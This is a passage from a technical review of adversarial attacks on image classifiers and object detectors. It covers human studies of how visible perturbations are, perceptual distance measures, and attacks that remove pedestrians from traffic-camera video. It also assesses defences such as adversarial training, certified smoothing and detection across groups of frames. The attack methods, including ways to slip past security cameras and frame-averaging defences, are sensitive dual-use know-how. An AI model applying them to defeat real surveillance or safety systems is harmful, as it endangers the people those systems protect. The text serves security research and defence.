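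In the cat image, people typically noticed a change to an 8×12-pixel rectangle at 35 grey levels and to a 101×101-pixel one at 12. When the perturbation changed 288 red values, they noticed it at 62 grey levels if the values were scattered at random and at 37 if they were around the cat's eyes. No norm that ignores the position of the changes can explain the second difference. The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of cubed absolute changes, fitted people's judgements best, but its value when they noticed a change still varied considerably.

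The data also give a rough threshold for noticing attack noise. On the macaw, people noticed noise from projected gradient descent at a median L2 norm of 1,049 on the 0–255 scale, a root-mean-square change of 2 grey levels. On the panda, they noticed noise from the fast gradient sign method at an average change of about 4 grey levels. Both are well below the limit of 8 grey levels that attacks on detectors commonly use. However, participants could watch the noise grow and return to the clean image at any time, which made the noise easier to notice.

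### Colour distance in place of the L2 norm

In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) keep Carlini and Wagner's search but measure the size of the perturbation differently, because the eye is more sensitive to some colour changes than others. They added the same random noise, up to 15 grey levels, to a bright green patch, once in the green channel and once in the blue. The noise was visible only in the green channel, although its norm was the same in both.

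Their attack, PerC-C&W, minimises

‖ΔE(x, x + δ)‖₂ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is Carlini and Wagner's loss and ΔE contains one colour difference for each pixel. The differences come from CIEDE2000, an international standard formula that combines differences in lightness, hue and strength of colour, with weights based on studies of human vision. A faster version, PerC-AL, avoids the search for c in much the same way as DDN. While the image does not yet fool the classifier, PerC-AL takes a step that strengthens the attack. Once it does, PerC-AL takes a step that reduces the colour difference.

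Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299×299 pixels, with a chosen wrong label for each. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. The last column gives the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel, which is the total colour difference divided by 299, the square root of the number of pixels.

| Attack | L2 norm | Largest change (grey levels) | Total colour difference | Per pixel |
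|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 | 0.38 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 | 0.23 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 | 0.19 |

PerC-C&W increased the L2 norm by a third and nearly doubled the largest change, but reduced the colour difference by 41%. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a CIEDE2000 difference below 1 as imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 as visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 as visible at a glance. All four attacks average well below 1, so it is unclear whether anyone would see the improvement, although a few pixels could still change visibly.

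Zhao and colleagues expect colour distance to matter more when the attacker wants a high-confidence error. In untargeted attacks at κ = 40, the average colour distance per pixel was 0.81 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.46 for PerC-C&W. Both averages are below 1, and the researchers support their claims about visibility with example images rather than tests with viewers. Their method works poorly in smooth areas with little colour, such as the asphalt and concrete that fill much of a traffic camera's view.

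### Learned perceptual distances

Another response is to let a neural network measure similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance called LPIPS, which works as follows:

1. Pass both images through an image classifier and record the intermediate values at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of values to length 1.
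3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Take the L2 distance between the two resulting lists.

Their strongest attack maximises

margin − λ × max(0, LPIPS distance − ε)

The margin is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score. The penalty is zero while the change to the image stays within the budget ε, and grows as the change exceeds it. A search adjusts the weight λ for each image, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

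Laidlaw and colleagues also compared LPIPS with human judgements. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second, and judged whether the two images were the same. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, and L2 correlated less closely. Because this correlation uses averages for the 21 combinations of attack and strength, it is good evidence that LPIPS can rank attacks by visibility, but much weaker evidence that it can predict whether someone will notice a particular perturbed image.

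Sen and colleagues had found that distances between a network's features matched human judgements less closely than ordinary norms did. They used only the last hidden layer of one network and included artificial changes such as solid rectangles, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

An attacker can also exploit a learned distance such as LPIPS. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that perturbations too small for people to notice can reverse such a metric's ranking of which images are more alike. An attack that minimises LPIPS may therefore find visible changes that barely raise the LPIPS value. A low value is stronger evidence that a perturbation is hard to see if the attack did not optimise for LPIPS.

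The older measure SSIM, which compares local brightness and contrast, has similar problems. In one example from Sharif and colleagues, two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while a picture and a noisy copy of it had only 0.77. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compiled a public database of human ratings for testing such measures, and tried fifteen of them.

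Recent papers draw more cautious conclusions from these scores. *RAID* (2025) reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 at 8/255, close to the 0.074 produced by cropping two pixels and resizing the image. Some of its perturbations were still visible on close inspection.

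### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent findings differ on how large a perturbation people can miss, partly because the studies test different things. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared face photographs side by side and said which one was perturbed or that both were the same. At a budget of 4/255 they did no better than chance, but at a larger budget many could spot the perturbation.

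In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order. They marked 42% of the perturbed images as perturbed at a budget of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Judging visibility from these rates also requires the share of clean images that participants marked as perturbed. If that share was also 27.4%, participants did no better than chance at a budget of 8.

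A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16. Participants saw 40 perturbed images, were told that exactly half were perturbed, and picked the 20 they thought most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, which shows that attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in visibility. The rates don't measure how often people detect an attack. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the rates average 50% no matter how visible the perturbations are.

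The difference is even larger for patches. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that chooses a patch's position and colours so that people are less likely to see it. Its 28 participants identified the perturbed image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a standard patch attack.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a small perturbation budget. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined physical examples and voted that an L-infinity limit of 16/255 was imperceptible. A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed participants an image perturbed at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image.

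Most security-camera operators never see the clean version of an attacked frame. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human studies of altered images, comes closer to this situation because its participants rate images one at a time for signs of modification and may never see the original. Operators have an advantage over these participants because they see moving images.

### Flicker and fixed patterns

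Single-image measures cannot distinguish a steady pattern from one that changes in every frame. The perturbations below all stay within 8 grey levels, so they all satisfy the same L-infinity limit. The last column gives the root-mean-square change in the perturbation between neighbouring frames.

| Perturbation | Size in each frame | Change between frames |
|---|---|---|
| The same pattern of ±8 in every frame | 8 | 0 |
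| Carried over, with one step of 2 per frame | up to 8 | at most 2 |
| New random signs of ±8 in every frame | 8 | 11.3 |
| Signs reversed in every frame | 8 | 16 |

A large change between frames can be visible as flicker, which is why the flickering attack on video classifiers penalises abrupt changes. But rapid changes can also hide a pattern, because the eye partly blends successive frames at high frame rates. If it blended two frames completely, the pattern with reversed signs would cancel out, the random patterns would average 5.7 grey levels, and the fixed pattern would stay at 8. A measure of flicker should therefore account for both the frame rate and the size of the changes.

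A universal perturbation doesn't flicker, but when the camera moves, the pattern stays fixed in the image while the scene shifts behind it. With a fixed camera, only moving people and vehicles reveal that the pattern is still. The nuclear norm doesn't capture either effect because it measures a single frame.

None of the human studies discussed here tested perturbed video, so they do not settle which kind of pattern is easier to see. Laidlaw and colleagues' procedure also removes the main sign of flicker, because the blank screen hides the sudden jump from one image to the next. A direct test would show people three versions of the same clip, with a fixed, a carried-over or a newly computed perturbation, all of the same size in each frame.

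### Measuring distortion against success

Phuc, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, made the trade-off between success and distortion part of the attack. Their method computes a perturbation for one image at a time:

1. Run the detector and mark all pixels inside the boxes it reports.
2. Compute the gradient of the detector's training loss, which combines errors in position, confidence and class.
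3. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add it to the marked pixels, so that the loss rises.
4. Repeat until the distortion or the success rate reaches a chosen value, no boxes remain, or the attack runs out of steps.

Stopping at a chosen distortion resembles a fixed-budget attack, and stopping at a chosen success rate resembles a minimum-norm attack. However, the distortion here is not a norm. It is 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation between the two images:

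distortion = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(x′ᵢ − x̄′) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(x′ᵢ − x̄′)²)

where x̄ and x̄′ are the average pixel values of the clean and perturbed images. Subtracting the averages removes any overall change in brightness, and dividing by the root removes any overall change in contrast. An image could become 50 grey levels brighter everywhere, or lose half its contrast, and still have a distortion of zero as long as no values were clipped.

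The percentages also make large changes look small. If the pixel values of a clean image have a standard deviation of 60 grey levels and the perturbation is unrelated to the image, the distortion corresponds to these root-mean-square changes:

| Distortion | Over the whole image | Inside boxes covering a quarter of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.7 grey levels | 3.4 grey levels |
| 1% | 8.5 | 17 |
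| 5.6% | 21 | 42 |
| 10% | 29 | 58 |

Phuc and colleagues plotted attack success against distortion for the five sizes of YOLOv8. A distortion of 10% gave a success rate above 80%, and more distortion raised it little further. The smallest model, YOLOv8n, was the easiest to fool, and the largest, YOLOv8x, was the hardest. In their example photograph of a bear, the distortion was 0.04% for YOLOv8n and 5.6% for YOLOv8x.

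The curve makes the attack look better than it is. It uses a confidence threshold of 0.75, so an object detected at 0.80 counts as missed once its score falls to 0.74. At lower thresholds, the same success rate required more distortion. The curve also lacks a comparison with random noise at the same distortion. In the *Phantom Sponges* tests, random noise of about 16 grey levels removed 85% of YOLOv5's detections, so noise alone might account for much of the success at 10%.

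The paper reports transfer results for eight detectors as mAP on COCO at a confidence threshold of 0.50, but it does not give the distortion of the images.

| Detector | Clean | Images made for this detector | Images made for YOLOv8n | Images made for YOLOv8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 25.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv8s | 33.3 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 2.9 |
| YOLOv8m | 37.0 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv8l | 38.9 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
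| YOLOv8x | 40.0 | 0.1 | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.9 | 0.1 | 13.6 | 5.3 |
| RetinaNet | 22.9 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Swin-T | 32.5 | 0.1 | 17.2 | 8.6 |

Images made for YOLOv8x transferred much better than those made for YOLOv8n. Phuc and colleagues suggest that a larger model produces perturbations that affect features shared by many detectors. A simpler explanation is that the YOLOv8x images contain more noise. In the bear example, the root-mean-square change for YOLOv8x is about 12 times that for YOLOv8n. Comparing transfer at equal distortion would distinguish between these explanations.

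The missing distortion figures are more of a problem given the results on Pascal VOC, where images made for YOLOv8n reduced YOLOv8x's mAP from 64.0 to 1.3. On COCO, images made for YOLOv8n left YOLOv8x with almost three quarters of its mAP. The paper calls its perturbations imperceptible but also notes that they become more visible on larger models, and it includes no tests with human viewers.

### Removing the object from the picture

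An attacker can also drop the norm limit and edit the person out of the frame. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, did this with footage from cameras at a road junction in South Carolina. For each frame, their attack works as follows:

1. A detector finds the pedestrians and draws a box around each.
2. For each box, the attack searches backwards for the latest frame in which no detected pedestrian overlapped that part of the picture.
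3. It copies the background from that frame over the pedestrian.
4. It blends a border around the copied patch into the current frame, and chooses the border width that leaves the smallest mismatch at the edge.

The attacker needs access to the video but not to the victim detector's weights. The camera must stay still. The attack cannot remove a pedestrian who has stood in the same place since the recording began, because no clean background exists for that spot.

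The attack reduced YOLO26's pedestrian detections by 97.59% at 1280×720 pixels and by 91.21% at 1920×1080. The reduction was smaller with Faster R-CNN, about 87%, partly because that detector often misclassified background as people both before and after the attack. The same detector apparently found the pedestrians and tested the result, so a different detector might still find people whom the first one had missed.

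The attack took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. That is about 6 to 14 frames per second, too slow to edit every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video in real time.

Hasan and colleagues report that, with YOLO26, the original and edited frames had an SSIM of 0.998 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels. Inside the edited pedestrian boxes, SSIM was only 0.50–0.55 and the ratio about 15.6 decibels. The whole-frame scores are high mainly because the pedestrians are small, so most of each frame is unchanged. The two ratios correspond to root-mean-square changes of 2.5 grey levels over the frame and 42 inside the boxes, which implies that the boxes cover only about 0.35% of the picture. If they covered a tenth of it, the same edits would give a whole-frame SSIM of about 0.95 and a ratio of about 26 decibels.

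The scores inside the boxes compare a person with the road behind that person, so even a perfect removal would score poorly, and the low scores don't show that the edit looks bad either. The edit also has a smaller L2 norm than a typical perturbation. At 1280×720 pixels it is about 16 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 52 for changing every value by 8 grey levels. Sharif and colleagues described this kind of case, where the norm is small but people would describe the picture differently, here because the pedestrian is gone.

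Three tools for detecting edited images did little better than chance at separating edited frames from originals, but they looked at one frame at a time. Hasan and colleagues evaluated 191 frames sampled two seconds apart, so their results do not show whether a patch jumps or flickers between consecutive frames. The researchers also did not ask people to watch the edited video, and a viewer might notice a shadow without a person or a pedestrian who vanishes halfway across the road.

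## Defences: robust training, guaranteed bounds and detection across frames

A defender can train a detector to resist perturbations, prove a limit on how far they can change its output, or check incoming frames for signs of an attack. Defensive distillation looked strong until Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits, so a convincing test needs an attacker who knows the defence. Capping the number of boxes addresses only delay attacks.

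### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training perturbs each training image to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, extended this method to detectors, limiting perturbations to 8 grey levels in the L-infinity norm.

Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the class and position errors in a detector's training loss often disagree about how to change a pixel, so an attack on their sum partly works against itself. For each image, their method therefore does the following:

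1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Take one step that raises the class error and, separately, one step that raises the position error.
3. Train on whichever of the two perturbed images has the higher total loss.

The detectors were SSD models trained on Pascal VOC. The figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and every attack had a limit of 8 grey levels.

| Training | Clean | Attack on class | Attack on position | DAG | R-AP |
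|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Adversarial, summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Adversarial, Zhang and Wang's method | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

On COCO, the detector's mAP under the R-AP attack rose from 2.8 to 16.5, but its mAP on clean images fell by about 30%, from 39.8 to 27.8.

Later tests were less favourable. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, point out that earlier evaluations used attack steps as large as the whole budget of 8 grey levels. If the perturbation starts at zero, such an attack can only change each pixel value by −8, 0 or 8. Li and colleagues retested three published methods on SSD with 20 steps of 2 grey levels. Under an attack on the class error, Zhang and Wang's method had an mAP of 19.6, compared with 20.7 for plain adversarial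 training. AARD, a 2022 method with a reported mAP of 41.5, fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector. AARD relied on a component that recognises attacked images, which an attacker could bypass by taking several small steps.

Li and colleagues then improved the training itself. They started from a backbone already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier, because robust training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are comparatively small. They trained the whole detector on attacked images, but updated the backbone at a tenth of the usual rate to preserve its robustness. To save time, they used each batch four times in a row and carried the perturbation over from one pass to the next, much like the one-step attacks on live video. This worked about as well as full adversarial training, which took ten attack steps per weight update.

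The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN, again as mAP at a threshold of 0.5. The attack targets the class error within the stated L-infinity limit.

| Dataset and limit | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 8/255 | Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| VOC, 8/255 | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| VOC, 8/255 | Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| COCO, 4/255 | Standard | 62.2 | 0.1 |
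| COCO, 4/255 | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| COCO, 4/255 | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| COCO, 4/255 | Adversarial, larger modern robust backbone | 56.5 | 33.3 |

The robust backbone improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The attacker had the weights and full gradients of the defended detector, so these results cover an attacker who knows the defence. The robust detectors were still weak on small objects, which matters for cameras that film people from a distance. On the stricter COCO average, three robust detectors with the smaller backbone scored only 5 to 7 on small objects under attack.

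None of these tests used a universal perturbation. Any universal perturbation within the limit is also available to an image-specific attacker, so it can't do more damage than the best image-specific one. But 20 gradient steps may not find that best one. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes a training method by Chen and colleagues that uses a "universal" perturbation, but there the word means that one perturbation attacks all the objects in an image.

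### Why training against one norm may not protect against another

Suppose a detector's score for an object is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε does the most damage by moving every value by ε against its weight, which lowers the score by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …). An L2 perturbation of size r can lower it by at most r × √(w₁² + w₂² + …). Two detectors that give the same clean score can therefore have different weaknesses:

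| Weights | Largest drop, L-infinity | Largest drop, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | ε | r |
| 100 weights of 0.02 | 2ε | 0.2r |

Training against L-infinity perturbations favours the first detector, and training against L2 perturbations favours the second.

L-infinity and L2 limits allow different perturbations. On a 300×300 colour image, SSD's usual size, changing every value by 8 grey levels gives an L2 norm of 16.3 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation with an L2 norm of only 2 can change 400 values by about 25 grey levels each. Training with an L-infinity limit of 8 never exposes a detector to changes that large.

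*LipSSD*, from July 2026, uses the network's design to defend against perturbations measured in the L2 norm. A layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its output never changes by more than its input does, measured in L2. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a stack of such layers has a constant of at most 1. LipSSD constrains SSD's convolutions in this way, but not the part that predicts box coordinates. A setting in the classification loss controls how much clean accuracy the detector gives up for robustness.

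On Pascal VOC, when both models were adversarially trained, LipSSD scored up to 15 mAP points higher than an ordinary SSD under attacks not used to train either model. These were white-box L2 attacks of 40 to 100 steps, so the results don't show how LipSSD would perform against the L-infinity attacks common in work on video.

### Bounding a box with noise and percentiles

Even a strong test can miss an attack that works. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presented the first defence for object detectors with a mathematical guarantee. The method, median smoothing, runs an existing detector on many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and takes the median of each box coordinate.

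Let f be one coordinate, such as the left edge of a box, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The guarantee covers every perturbation with an L2 norm up to ε, and the proof works as follows:

1. Choose a position y. Let q be the probability that the left edge is at or below y on a noisy copy of the clean image.
2. Adding δ to the image moves the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖₂. The old and new noise distributions overlap, which limits how much q can change. At worst, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
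3. Choose y so that q = Φ(ε/σ). For any allowed δ, the probability is then still at least Φ(0) = 50%, so the median on the attacked image is at or below y.
4. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit.

If f_p(x) is the value below which a share p of the noisy results fall, then

f_p(x) at p = Φ(−ε/σ) ≤ median for x + δ ≤ f_p(x) at p = Φ(ε/σ)

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36 on the 0–1 scale. The ratio ε/σ is 1.44, so the bounds are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles of the left edge are at pixels 96 and 105, no perturbation with an L2 norm up to 0.36 can move the median outside that range.

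The median matters because its bound gets tighter when the noisy results are close together, whereas the bound for the mean depends on the full range of possible outputs. For an edge whose mean position is in the middle of a 416-pixel image, the mean's bound would run from pixel 31 to pixel 385, however close together the noisy results were.

The true percentiles are unknown, so the method estimates them from 2,000 noisy copies. To be 99.999% confident of each bound, it uses more extreme results, roughly the 100th and 1,900th in sorted order instead of the 150th and 1,850th.

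Each of the box's four coordinates has an upper and a lower limit, which gives 16 extreme boxes to check. The detection counts as guaranteed if the worst one still has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object and the label cannot change. For a 100×100 box centred on the object, limits of 5 pixels either way give a worst IoU of 0.81, while limits of 20 pixels give 0.36.

A detector's output varies in length and order, so "the left edge of box 3" may refer to different objects in different noisy copies of the image. Chiang and colleagues grouped the boxes by label and by position in a 3×3 grid, then sorted them within each group. They also removed most of the noise with a separate network before running the detector. Without that step, YOLOv3's clean mAP would have been 9.5 instead of about 32.

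These are their results on 5,000 COCO images, as mAP at a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the minimum accuracy guaranteed under any L2 perturbation up to 0.36.

| Detector | Original | Smoothed | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the defence. Chiang and colleagues ran the DAG attack against the smoothed detector. It lowered recall by only 1.1%, and they concluded that the true robustness is probably much higher than the guaranteed level. But the attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies, so a better attack might have lowered recall further.

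The proof covers every δ within the radius, including carried-over perturbations, so a universal perturbation has no advantage. The guarantee applies to each frame separately, so repeating δ throughout a clip does not weaken it.

The radius is far too small to cover the attacks in the earlier sections. An L2 norm of 0.36 spread evenly over a 416×416 colour image changes each value by 0.13 grey levels. In an 8-bit image, the radius allows a change of one grey level in about 8,400 values, or 1.6% of the total. A universal perturbation of 8 grey levels everywhere has an L2 norm about 63 times the radius. The method is also too slow for live video. A detector that normally runs at 30 frames per second would need more than a minute to process the 2,000 copies of a single frame.

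Later guarantees cover small changes too. *VerifIoU* (2024) computes how far pixel changes can move a box and how low its IoU can then fall. It proved that every tested box in MNIST images kept an IoU of at least 0.5 when each pixel value changed by up to 0.0002 (0.05 grey levels if the values run from 0 to 1). A simpler calculation proved this for 77% to 97% of those boxes, but for hardly any in LARD, a collection of runway images.

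Smoothing is particularly weak for L-infinity limits, because its L2 radius must cover a change to every pixel at once. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which tests a faster version on classifiers, attributes its small L-infinity radii to theoretical limits. For detectors, box regression and NMS add to the difficulty, and *LipSSD* still describes guaranteed defences as at an early stage.

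### Removing a universal perturbation

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, designed the first defence specifically for universal perturbations, using image classifiers. It works in three steps:

1. A "rectifying" network alters the incoming image. Its training teaches it to produce an image that the classifier labels as it would label the clean one.
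2. A detector subtracts the altered image from the original, splits the difference into fine and coarse patterns, and decides whether the image contains a perturbation.
3. If so, the classifier receives the altered image. Otherwise it receives the original.

The perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10 on the 0–255 scale. For each norm, Akhtar and colleagues trained the defence on 20 computed perturbations and many synthetic mixtures of them, then tested it on five others. Half the test images were clean.

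With GoogLeNet, the detector was right on 94.6% of images in the L2 test and 98.5% in the L-infinity test. The defended classifier kept 97.4% and 96.4% of its clean accuracy in the respective tests. An undefended one would have kept roughly 60%, since half the images were clean and the perturbations fooled it on at least 80% of the rest. The choice of norm also mattered here, as a detector trained on L2 perturbations was right on only 81.3% of images in the L-infinity test.

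Akhtar and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence. They acknowledge that an attacker with access to the rectifying network could follow gradients through it and the classifier together, and they suggest keeping the network secret. They also argue, without testing this, that their detector would catch the stronger perturbations more easily.

Checking video frames one by one can produce many false alarms. If the 5.4% error rate in the L2 test applied equally to clean and attacked images, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce about 97 false alarms a minute.

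### Testing a group of frames

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a group of images for attacks by comparing it with a reference set of clean images. A classifier first turns each image into a list of features, taken from the layer before its output. USAD then compares how widely the features spread within each set and how they respond when it adds random noise to every image. It adds noise because attacked images tend to lie near a decision boundary and react less stably.

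USAD combines the two comparisons into one number, allowing for the overlap between them. It then shuffles the images between the two sets many times, recalculating the number each time, and raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. If both sets come from the same source, shuffling should make no systematic difference, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on 65 attacked videos from the action-recognition dataset UCF101, which showed people applying eye make-up or doing archery. A sparse attack had fooled a video classifier on all of them. USAD compared 40-frame clips of clean and attacked video from the same class. It detected 53 of the 65 attacks (81.5%) and raised no false alarms when both clips were clean.

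This is encouraging but limited evidence for detection systems. The attack targeted a label for a whole clip rather than boxes, and the test covered only two kinds of scene. If there were also 65 clean comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 4.5% despite zero alarms. It is also unclear from the description whether the reference was a different video or the clean version of the attacked one. Comparing against the clean version would be much easier, but no defender has it during a real attack.

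Zhou and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 images to test an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker, limited to L-infinity perturbations of at most 4/255, tried to fool the classifier while keeping USAD's measure low. The table shows the share of attacked groups that the test detected.

| Images in the group | Spread only, ordinary attack | Spread only, informed attacker | USAD, ordinary attack | USAD, informed attacker |
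|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 32.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 61.4% | 100% | 100% |

The informed attacker could largely hide the change in spread, but had more difficulty hiding both signals. Larger groups helped the defender in every case. USAD also detected L0, L1 and L2 attacks on images, so it is not limited to one norm.

Detection is harder when a smaller share of the images is attacked. In groups of 50 images, USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% of the time when 20% were. Zhou and colleagues show that if the attacked share is halved, detection needs about four times as many images to be equally reliable. Enlarging the group helps only up to a point if the reference set stays the same size.

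USAD might also miss some universal perturbations, because it does not detect changes in the average of the features unless their spread or response to noise changes too. A universal perturbation that pushes many images towards the same few labels could shift the average without changing either. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that adds a test of the average, but it detected fewer weak attacks on CIFAR-10.

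### Averaging frames

Averaging frames is a simple way to expose a perturbation that repeats in every frame. Suppose a universal perturbation adds or subtracts 4 grey levels at every pixel value, and changes in the scene make each value vary between frames with a standard deviation of 20. If the frames are independent, averaging T of them divides the scene's standard deviation by √T, to 4 levels at T = 25, but leaves the perturbation unchanged. If the perturbation's signs are instead chosen at random for each frame, averaging shrinks it by a factor of √T too.

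| Frames averaged | Remaining variation of the scene | Fixed perturbation | New random perturbation per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 900 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.13 |

If frames were independent, averaging 30 seconds of video at 30 frames per second would leave the fixed pattern six times as strong as the remaining variation. Real frames are not independent, so the gain is smaller. If the view changes completely only once a second, the 900 frames reduce variation about as much as 30 independent frames would, and the scene's variation falls only to 3.7. A carried-over perturbation falls between the two cases, because averaging preserves the part of it that stays the same during the averaging period.

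The method works best when the camera moves, because the scene blurs into a smooth average while a perturbation δ added after image capture stays on the same pixels. With a fixed camera, the background b stays on the same pixels too, and the average tends towards b + δ. The defender cannot tell from this average alone whether a faint stripe belongs to a wall or to the attack.

A clean recording from before the attack would help, because subtracting its average from the average of the attacked frames leaves δ, along with any changes in light, weather and parked cars since then. USAD has a similar weakness, because it tests whether two sets of images differ, which they can do without an attack. Consecutive frames from a fixed camera also count as far fewer independent images than the number of frames. Turning the camera slightly would separate the background from the perturbation more cleanly.

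An attacker who expects the defender to average pixels across frames could rotate among several universal perturbations. Ten perpendicular patterns of 4 grey levels, used equally often, average to about 1.3 grey levels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found nearly perpendicular universal perturbations for classifiers, so this is realistic, though frequent switching would add flicker. Neither Akhtar and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested pixel averaging, so how well it would work against such an attacker is unknown.
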